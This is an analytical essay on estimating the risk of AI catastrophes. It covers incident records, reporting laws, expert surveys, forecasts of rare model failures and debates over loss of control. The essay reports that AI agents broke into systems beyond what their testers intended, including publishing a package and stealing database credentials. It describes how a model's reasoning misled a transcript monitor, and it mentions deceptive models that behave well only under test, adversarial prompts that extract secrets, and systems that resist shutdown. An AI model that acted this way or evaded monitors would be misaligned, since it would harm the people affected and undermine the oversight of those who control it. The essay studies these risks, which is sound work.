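Anthropic tested its monitors on the same three incidents. The classifiers that normally block hacking requests would have stopped all three, but Anthropic had turned them off during the incidents, as is usual in tests of hacking ability. A separate classifier, which reviews an agent's actions before they take effect, would probably have stopped two. Three incidents are too few to establish a failure rate, because a safeguard that fails 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of working three times in a row.

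The tests also revealed a dependence between safeguards. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning. That reasoning described the internet as a simulation, and the monitor, itself a language model, treated that description as true.

If a model acts recklessly in 1 in 10 cases and a monitor misses 1 in 10 reckless acts, multiplying the two rates gives a 1 in 100 chance of an undetected reckless act. But if the reasoning that accompanies the reckless act also misleads the monitor, the true chance is close to 1 in 10. A third safeguard that reads the same reasoning might hardly lower it.

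There are only scattered observations of outside defences. The software repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them, which probably kept the damage small. One of the 15 still leaked the credentials that the model used to enter its database.

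None of these events provides data on the last branch, the step from a stolen database to a million deaths. The range from one in a million to one in a hundred mostly reflects uncertainty about that step, so better measurements of the earlier branches would narrow the range only a little.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Where measured rates are missing, analysts can ask experts for estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they calculated the expected damage in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes.

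Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage attacks would cause without AI, using historical data and expert review. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI systems that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. For one kind of attack, they ran a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To cover all nine kinds of attack, they also had language models play the part of experts.

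The AI systems of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the hacking problems became harder. The language models often predicted smaller increases than the humans. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and published them partly so that experts could identify where they disagree.

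Such a model would not fill the gap in the precursor sum. It covers attacks that people carry out with AI, whereas in the break-ins the models went beyond what their testers intended. It also gives average damage, which could be the same for many small attacks as for a few enormous ones.

The 22 experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reached no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. The paper adds that most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related.

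Assuming that the steps are independent can greatly change the estimated probability. Suppose that an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that experts think an AI system's chance of success at each step is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The average is 0.6, so if the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. If the chance is instead either 0.9 at every step or 0.3 at every step, the probability is the average of 0.9^10 and 0.3^10, or about 17%. That is about 29 times as high, even though the average for each step is still 0.6.

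One of the two leading proposals that the paper reviews uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Representing this dependence requires many more estimates. An event that depends on ten others, each of which either happens or doesn't, can require 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. The usual form of the network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond.

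Participants warned that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because they include only the scenarios that someone chose to model. They also saw a more modest use for such models in comparing safeguards, since two models with different estimates of total damage may still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. Nuclear analysts similarly found it easier to rank precursors than to estimate their absolute probabilities.

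### Four years without a catastrophe

No one can test an AI risk model against past catastrophes in the way that engineers can test a flood model against flood records. The absence of a catastrophe provides only a little evidence. If the expected number of catastrophes from the six break-ins was 0.06, there was still about a 94% chance that none would occur. If it was 0.000006, the chance was nearly 100%, so the fact that none occurred barely favours the lower figure.

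No AI failure killed a million people in the four years since late 2022, when ChatGPT was released and chatbots came into wide use. Analysts usually treat a rate as incompatible with such a record, at 95% confidence, if it implies a chance below 5% of seeing no such failure. For a Poisson process, solving exp(−rate × T) = 0.05 gives an upper limit on the rate of about 3/T, where T is the number of years.

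| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.01 |

A rate of 0.75 per year means a 53% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next year. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but their reasons don't come from the four-year record. That record also does little to settle more realistic disagreements, because four years without a catastrophe are only 1.4 times as likely if the rate is 1% per year as if it is 10%.

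The limit is even weaker if the risk has been growing. If the rate doubled every year, most of the risk came in the latest year, so the record rules out only a current rate above 1.6 per year.

With no catastrophe in 481 million transcripts, the rate is below about one in 160 million per transcript, if the transcripts are all alike. This limit sounds more reassuring than one based on years without a catastrophe, but it still allows up to six catastrophes a year at a company that runs a billion such transcripts annually.

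### What companies will have to report

The nuclear programme used reports that plants had to file by law. Governments have begun to require reports from AI companies too, but mostly about harm that has already occurred. The table's definitions come from a comparison by Sidhu and colleagues, and New York's deadline comes from a November 2026 report in the trade publication The Paypers.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
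|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
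| New York, RAISE Act | The same events as in California | 72 hours |

Article 73 applies to companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review, so these reports may take years to accumulate. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

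California's law covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, and has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could in principle check whether a company reports everything it should, as the NRC's inspectors do at nuclear plants.

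The EU's definition leaves out near-accidents. California's and New York's definitions include one kind, in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Anthropic's four break-ins would probably not have qualified as reportable incidents under California's law. Nobody died or was hurt, the known damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars), and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what the models had done. A regulator who relied on these reports could miss the events that a precursor analyst needs.

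These laws don't make the reports public, so outside researchers will have to rely on summaries. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's reports, must produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

Most public information about the break-ins comes from the companies' statements and from journalists. Anthropic has published a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but has withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. It has also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to its transcripts and staff.

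Such access matters because a short public report rarely reveals the cause of an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. Public databases seldom include these, partly because the logs can contain private data. Anthropic had the logs from the start but still changed its explanation between July and September, after replaying the transcripts.

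### A confidential alternative

Aviation collects reports of near-accidents through a neutral party instead of the regulator. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop pointed to this system, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, as an example for AI because it was a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. They also suggested legal protection for companies that report in good faith, since a company that discloses a danger before fixing it could otherwise be sued.

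A confidential system would probably produce more reports, but as in aviation, voluntary reports could not show how often such events occur. The system would also miss events that nobody had noticed, a problem that is less common in aviation. A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it, whereas Anthropic took months to discover some of its break-ins. Automated monitoring does not solve this by itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

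An AI version would therefore have to require companies to search their logs regularly, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts. If companies also reported how many runs they searched, what kind of work the runs involved and which safeguards were on, analysts could measure exposure and begin to estimate how often each safeguard fails.

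## Tests of extrapolation on AI models

Incident records can't show whether small AI failures predict catastrophic ones, because they contain no catastrophe and miss an unknown share of the small failures. Tests on AI models avoid both problems. A researcher can ask a model thousands of questions, record every error, forecast the worst errors from part of the data and check the forecast against the rest.

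Developers can use test results to forecast risk over more queries of the same kind, for example by testing a model on 1,000 requests to estimate the risk over 100,000 similar ones. These forecasts have had some success. Forecasts can also cover harder or new conditions that the test did not include, but those for harder conditions have been much too low.

### Scoring how wrong an answer is

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 open-weight language models, which anyone can download, on 10,000 factual questions. The questions covered eight subjects, including law and biology, at five levels of difficulty. Other language models scored how wrong each answer was, from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event 2, an answer built around a false central claim 3, and an invented court case 4.

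Wang then fitted the models' errors to the Gutenberg–Richter law, which seismologists use for earthquakes. Under this law, earthquakes become 10^b times rarer with each extra point of magnitude, so a low b means a heavy tail. The models' values of b ranged from about 0.6 to 1.25, so errors one point worse were between 4 and 18 times rarer.

Wang also fitted five distributions to the scores. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a power law with a cutoff for four, an exponential for four and a pure power law for none. Harm could still follow a power law. Earthquake magnitudes are logarithms, so an exponential distribution of magnitudes corresponds to a power law for the size of the shaking. If each point on Wang's scale meant ten times as much harm, an exponential distribution of scores would likewise correspond to a power law for harm, and b would be its tail exponent, α − 1.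 The data don't show how much harm a point represents.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Wang used each model's errors on the two easiest levels to predict how many errors of at least 3 it would make on the two hardest, and set the criteria for success in advance. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the models was 0.44, against a target of 0.75. Four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were too low.

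Wang concludes that the main problem was a shift in level, meaning that the hard questions raised the number of errors at every severity. The slopes were similar, with b averaging 0.92 for easy questions and 0.96 for hard ones. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a model makes 100 errors of severity 1 or more on the easy questions, 10 of severity 2 or more and one of severity 3 or more. On the same number of hard questions, it makes 300, 30 and three. The slope is the same, but a forecast for the hard questions based on the easy ones is too low by a factor of three at every severity.

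In the terms used for incidents, α carried over to the new conditions on average, but λ did not. Wang could measure the change in level only because the test included the hard questions.

Individual models' slopes also changed in ways the average doesn't show. The difference between a model's two slopes had a standard deviation of 0.22, enough to change a forecast by a factor of about 2.7 over two points on the scale. These changes went in both directions, so they can't explain why so many forecasts were too low, but they would have made some forecasts inaccurate even if Wang had known the level.

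### A trend that depends on the threshold

Wang's main result is that models with similar error rates can have very different slopes. This was true of 85 of the 210 pairs when the scores followed human ratings, and of 31 when they came from the language-model judges alone. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got about 59% of questions wrong but had slopes of 0.66 and 1.12.

DeepSeek has a much heavier tail by that measure, but the two models made severe errors equally often. The paper's counts work out to about 4,260 errors with a severity of at least 3 for each model per million questions. The fitting thresholds probably explain this mismatch. In the full data, the threshold was 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so the slopes describe different parts of the severity scale.

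The threshold also determines whether larger models appear to have heavier or lighter tails. The table shows the results for 14 "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every word.

| Fitting threshold | Correlation between model size and b | Tails of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen separately for each model | −0.56 | Heavier |
| 1.5 for every model | +0.84 | Lighter |
| 0.5 for every model | +0.79 | Lighter |

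Wang considers both trends real. In this view, large models make relatively few moderate errors, but a greater share of their worst errors are extreme. The negative correlation was even stronger with human ratings, at −0.86 for 11 models.

Another possible cause is that the scale stops at 4. If every half-point step halves the number of errors, Wang's formula gives a b of about 0.59 with a threshold of 0.5, but 0.81 with a threshold of 3, because the missing scores above 4 would have raised the average. Five of the six models with a threshold of 3 had nine billion parameters or fewer, so their tails would look lighter than those of larger models even if the true tails were identical.

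A model with a heavier tail can still make fewer severe errors in total. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, made errors of at least 3 about 20 times as often as Llama 4 Maverick, one of the larger ones.

The scores were also noisy. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, single judges reached 0.37 and the average of two reached 0.55, compared with 0.85 for the average of three human raters on a sample of 519 answers. A person who checked 340 answers that had scored 2 found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. When the scale was reduced from nine levels to five, the ranking of the models by slope had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original ranking. The MIT tracker's incident ratings have only five positive levels.

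Wang found that the type of error changes with severity. Failures to recall a fact made up 71% of the mildest errors and 14% of the most severe, while invented content rose from none to 39%. This could mean small errors are weak evidence about large ones, but the severity scale partly guarantees the result because it defines its top two levels as fabrication.

### From hundreds of queries to tens of thousands

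Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a group mostly from Anthropic, had more success with a narrower task. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they estimated how likely a model is to produce a particular harmful output when it receives far more queries than its developers tested. A query that doesn't produce the output in one test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. They measured that chance for each test query, so they had useful data even when no test produced the harmful output.

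The highest chances tend to follow a pattern in which the exponent shrinks by the same fraction with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of producing the output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, as the method assumes, one query in 10,000 would have at least a 0.2% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 1.7% chance.

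In mathematical terms, a query with chance p gets the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and the forecast extends a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three standard forms. The line is straight if that form is the Gumbel distribution, which Jones and colleagues assume partly by analogy with the regular way that language models improve with training.

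They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest chance that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others would produce the harmful output. They also forecast how many queries would exceed a given chance, and the probability that at least one answer in up to 500,000 would contain the harmful output. The table expresses their average errors as factors and compares them with the errors of a lognormal fitted to all the test queries instead of the top ten.

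| Quantity forecast | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance for any query | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a given chance | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

Of the forecasts of the highest chance, 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The typical error was a factor of 47, so the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts using the lognormal. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

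These results are useful to a developer who would otherwise see no failures and conclude that there was no risk. But the tests extrapolated at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six. The tests also fixed the harmful output in advance. The method forecasts how likely that output becomes as queries accumulate, and does not extrapolate from mild outputs to worse ones.

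### Rare kinds of query

Jones and colleagues assumed that the later queries would resemble the test queries. They did not study what happens when users find new applications or attackers adapt to the model. Even without such changes, the forecast can fail if a few queries are of an especially dangerous kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest chance was too low for all eleven models. One possible reason is that real prompts vary more than queries generated from a single set of instructions.

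They show how this can happen with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Most prompts that try to extract it are moderately difficult to resist, but about one in 300 contains text that an algorithm has optimised to break the model. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment with 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, a line fitted to its highest scores describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits. Incident records that mix several processes have the same weakness.

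Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the worst scores in the deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In a simple navigation game with rare traps, the factor was 14, but training the agent only to play better worked about as well.

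A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would make a prompt riskier. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three.

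They also tested a change in conditions by making forecasts from only the mildest type of prompt and checking them against the other types. Before training, this change raised the squared error from about 3 to 14. Training under the same change reduced the squared error by a factor of 59, but required samples of the harder prompts. No one has yet shown that the method helps with conditions that can't be sampled in advance, or on models with more than eight billion parameters. It could make future systems easier to forecast, but it can't improve forecasts based on incidents that have already happened.

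### One query, many answers

The same query can also produce different answers, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its most likely answer, but complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times.

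The researchers used importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful answer from fewer samples. They altered the model so that it complied more often, collected harmful answers from the altered version, and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. However, harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could change the chance by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

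Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended a small model with a version of it that rarely refuses. As they moved the blend towards the original model, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in roughly a straight line, which they extended to estimate the original model's compliance rate. With up to 30 times fewer answers, the method was as good as ordinary sampling at separating requests that the model sometimes complied with from those it never complied with in 100,000 attempts. This tested how well the method ranks requests, so it doesn't show that the estimated rates were accurate. They also warn that the line may not be straight in other settings.

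### Estimating failures without an example

Some failures may be too rare for any search to find, and a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could also hide its failures. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed estimating the chance of such failures from a model's internal workings. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an action that is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active 1% of the time, the chance that all 20 are active is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, when they are independent, but 1% when they always occur together. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how well the analyst understands the connections between the features.

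When the center published the proposal in 2024, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, with extrapolation from the model's internal activity. It tested both on small language models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

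The best method for estimating the probability of rare outputs depends on which errors matter most. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) note that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. They developed another method that uses internal activity to move towards the rare output in stages and multiplies the chances of passing each stage. It often did best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. Someone assessing a catastrophic risk might reasonably prefer the older method.

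In 2025 the center adopted a more specific goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks produce. It has since reached that goal for one simple case, basic neural networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates calculated without running the networks. The error was below 30% for some events 100 times rarer than ordinary sampling could detect with similar computing effort. But these networks were untrained, and the method relies on their randomness. Extending it to trained networks remains unsolved.

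Even a perfect method of this kind would give the chance of failure only for a specified range of inputs. The center acknowledges that the estimate could be very uninformative about real use if the inputs there differ. For instance, a deceptive model might wait for a particular event that its developers had not thought to include in that range.

### Test scores and real harm

These tests score the severity of an answer, but the severity of an incident depends on what happens afterwards. On Wang's scale, an invented book scores 4 even if the reader discovers within a minute that it doesn't exist. A wrong number in a medical answer might score only 2 but lead to the death of someone who acts on it. The same answer could also be harmless to one user and seriously harm a thousand others, depending on who relies on it and whether anyone checks it.

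Jones and colleagues also did not measure harm directly. In most of their tests, a model failed if it produced a specific sentence or keyword about a dangerous substance. Turning such information into an attack would also require materials, skill and intent, which the tests left out. If those factors stayed the same, a tenfold rise in the chance of a harmful answer might lead to ten times as many attacks that use one, but it would not show how many people each attack would kill.

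Real harm also has no maximum, unlike Wang's scale, which ends at 4. To convert test results into a distribution of deaths or losses, researchers would need to record the consequences of a sample of failures in actual use, including the many that caused no harm. None of these studies did so.

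## Whether a catastrophe would come from the same process as recorded incidents

The AI catastrophes that experts fear most look little like recorded incidents. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to make biological weapons, or they could lose control of it. An uncontrolled system might copy itself, resist shutdown and attack a society's infrastructure. Incident databases contain many scams, deepfakes, crashes and bad answers from chatbots. Extrapolating from these incidents to extinction makes sense only if the same process produces both.

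### The continuity argument

The argument that a catastrophe would come from the same process as recorded incidents starts with other disasters. Wars, epidemics and famines vary continuously in size, and the larger ones are rarer. In Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, events ten times as deadly were about ten times rarer. If AI harms follow a similar pattern, as the argument assumes, extinction must be much rarer than a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which must be much rarer than one that kills a million people. No AI failure has killed a million people, so extinction seems very unlikely.

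The premise about other disasters mostly fits the historical records, although the largest releases of radiation from nuclear plants may be dragon kings. No comparable record supports the premise about AI. The online essay *The curve of AI death* defends it as a starting assumption, arguing that the case for sudden extinction rests on "pre-paradigmatic thought experiments" and is too weak to displace it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, rejects any comparison between accidents that cause mass deaths and extinction from AI, arguing that the two are too different. That objection undermines low estimates as much as high ones. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that extinction from any cause would require events that were historically very improbable or have no precedent.

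The premise that a catastrophe would come from the same process as recorded incidents would gain support if AI accidents over the coming decades killed hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of people, with the frequency falling steadily as the death toll rose. An enormous accident that followed only small ones would count against it.

Vasco Grilo, whose estimates for extinction by war appear above, has made the argument most explicitly. He fitted a power law to forecasts of small AI catastrophes on Metaculus, a forecasting website, rather than to records of past incidents. He got a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes human extinction by 2100.

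### Checking the exponent

Grilo also used the argument against a higher estimate. In an online exchange, another commenter gave a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30% chance that it would then cause extinction, a combined chance of 6%. Grilo replied that, according to power laws fitted to war deaths, an event ten times as large is about 40 times (10^1.60) rarer. A 6% chance that everyone dies would then imply a 239% chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies, which is impossible.

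The 1.60 is the average of several published estimates collected in *How bad could a war get*, an essay that Stephen Clare co-wrote. The essay defines α as the exponent in x^−α and notes that the mean is infinite when α is below 2, so 1.60 is the density exponent and the tail exponent is 0.60. The two are easy to confuse because the essay also describes an event twice as large as 2^α times less likely, which is true of the density but not of the chance of reaching a given size. With a tail exponent of 0.60, a disaster ten times larger is only about four times rarer, and the implied chance that a tenth of humanity dies is 24%, which is alarming but not absurd.

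The argument is stronger for smaller disasters. With a tail exponent of 0.60, a 6% chance of extinction within ten years implies about 13 AI disasters with at least a million deaths in the same period, and about 3,300 with at least 100 deaths, or nearly one a day. The incident databases contain no evidence of such a rate. The 6% estimate is therefore inconsistent with a single power law of this kind for AI.

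### Disasters that kill no one or everyone

The commenter who disagreed with Grilo rejected the power law. They thought a superintelligent system would kill either everyone or no one, and put the chance of a disaster killing about a tenth of humanity within ten years at roughly 1 in 1,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction likely, expressed the same view on the Manifold prediction market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. He wrote that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. The reasoning is that a system able to kill hundreds of millions of people who are trying to stop it has already defeated the defences that protect everyone else, and has little reason to stop if it treats people as obstacles.

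Yudkowsky allowed for one exception, where someone uses a weaker AI to create a pandemic. The death toll would then depend on the pathogen and how people respond, as in other epidemics. Misuse might therefore produce a continuous range of death tolls even if loss of control did not, and a forecast would then need a separate tail distribution for each.

Another user asked him which parameter has a threshold at which AI goes from killing no one to killing everyone. One candidate is the system's strength relative to that of everyone opposing it. If each success makes the next one easier, contests between unequal sides will tend to end in complete victory or early defeat. But growth also leads to further growth in epidemics and wars, yet they produce many disasters of intermediate size.

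Some forecasts match the clustering view. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) derived these chances for the 21st century from Metaculus forecasts.

| Cause | 10% to 95% of humanity dies | More than 95% dies |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| Nuclear war | 9.2% | 0.4% |
| Synthetic biology | 8.7% | 0.9% |

If a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, these forecasts put the chance that it kills nearly everyone at 75% when the cause is AI, but only 4% when the cause is nuclear war. The forecasts are also inconsistent, because they put the chance that more than 95% of people die from any cause at 4.2%, which is lower than the chance from AI alone. And they don't provide independent support for clustering, since the forecasters may have found the same arguments persuasive.

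From these forecasts, Grilo estimated a 2.8% chance of extinction from AI this century, about 700 times his figure of 0.004%. The lower figure covers only malfunctions, but the method also makes a large difference. Both estimates start from Metaculus forecasts. The higher one uses forecasts of enormous catastrophes, while the lower one extends forecasts of small catastrophes along a power law.

Incident records could never confirm the hypothesis that AI disasters kill either everyone or no one, because nobody would be left to read them after a disaster that killed everyone. Several AI disasters with death tolls between a thousand and a hundred million would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The absence of such disasters is only weak evidence for it, because we would also expect none for a long time if death tolls followed a power law and disasters were rare. Simulated attacks might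 be more informative. Researchers could give an AI system steadily more skill and see whether the share of simulated defences it defeats rises gradually or jumps from almost none to almost all.

### A small weight on another model

Grilo's opponent made a second objection, which doesn't depend on clustering being likely. Suppose someone gives a 99% probability to the power law, which implies a 0.004% chance of extinction, and 1% to a model that implies a 6% chance. The combined chance is about 0.064%, nearly all of it from the model this person considers almost certainly wrong. To keep the total below 0.008%, they would have to give that model a probability of less than about 0.07%.

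A reply to Grilo in *Can a war cause human extinction* raises a related objection to extremely low probabilities, that almost no evidence could change them. If the yearly chance of extinction by war starts at 6 in 100 trillion, evidence a million times more likely when extinction is coming than when it is not would raise it to only about 6 in 100 million.

Grilo answered the objection about AI by arguing that a power law probably overstates the chance of extinction, since real tails usually thin out faster near the top. This might justify an even lower estimate within his model, but it doesn't reduce the weight given to a different model. That weight needs a justification, because otherwise anyone could raise the estimate by inventing a frightening model and assigning it 1%. A mechanism that worked in simulations would justify more weight, and repeated failures to produce one would justify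 less.

### Asking for the whole curve

*The curve of AI death* proposes using prediction markets to estimate the tail directly. Markets on extinction are poor guides because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. The essay's anonymous author therefore opened a series of markets on smaller disasters. In each, traders bet on whether a single AI disaster will kill at least a certain number of people.

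Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* only counts disasters in which AI was the main cause and acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement. Harm caused while correctly following authorised orders doesn't count. The table shows the prices in April 2025. For comparison, the last column takes the same chance of a disaster with 100 deaths as the market prices and extrapolates from it using the tail exponent for wars, 0.60.

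| Deaths, at least | Market | With the tail exponent of wars |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 2.4% |
| 1 million | 25% | 0.6% |
| 10 million | 18% | 0.15% |
| 100 million | 16% | 0.04% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 0.01% |

At a billion deaths, the two columns differ by a factor of about 700. The market's curve is also much flatter in places, with 100 million deaths almost as likely as 10 million. Overall, it corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.19, far below that of any record discussed above.

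The prices are weak evidence. The market on 10 million deaths had nine traders, who bet play money, and few traders will correct an error if the payout is 15 years away. The prices also depend on how the question is defined. The market's creator had not decided whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen. A narrower Manifold question, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, implied about a 15% chance by 2040, compared with 25% in the table.

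Larger and more recent surveys also imply a very heavy tail. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with an outstanding record, said 70%. The median expert gave the following chances of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

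| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If we start from the 62% and apply the tail exponent of wars, the chance of the larger catastrophe by 2050 is about 0.005%. The experts' figures of 1% and 5% are roughly 200 and 1,000 times as high. Some of the 62% covers events that are costly but kill few people, so the gap is probably even wider than this. Most of these experts evidently don't expect AI disasters to become rarer with size as quickly as wars do.

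Such estimates also depend on the question asked. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5%, assuming no additional safety measures. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a lower probability, although its question required only 50 deaths or the same financial loss. It gave a 25% chance that such an event would happen by 2031 if one happened at all, which together with the 62% for 2050 implies an overall chance of roughly 16%. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

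Incidents over the next few decades can test the lower end of these curves. If AI disasters with 100 deaths prove much rarer than forecasters expected, the same forecasters' estimates for larger disasters will look less credible too. But an accurate forecast for 100 deaths would not show that the forecast for a billion deaths was right.

### More capable systems

Even if AI incidents have followed a single power law so far, more capable and autonomous systems could change it. In the expert survey above, the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Forecasters explained that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

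The effect of greater capability on the incident record depends on what it changes. Suppose it doubles the severity of every incident. If α is 1.7, incidents above any large size become about 1.6 times (2^0.7) as common, but α stays the same, so an analyst who looked only for a change in α would miss the increase.

A ceiling on how much harm AI systems can cause would be harder to deal with. Today's systems might be unable to kill more than, say, 1,000 people in one failure, because they can't carry out a long plan against resistance. The tail of recorded death tolls would then end near 1,000, and a forecast based on the record would be accurate until someone built a system that could kill more. The old data would not indicate where the new ceiling was.

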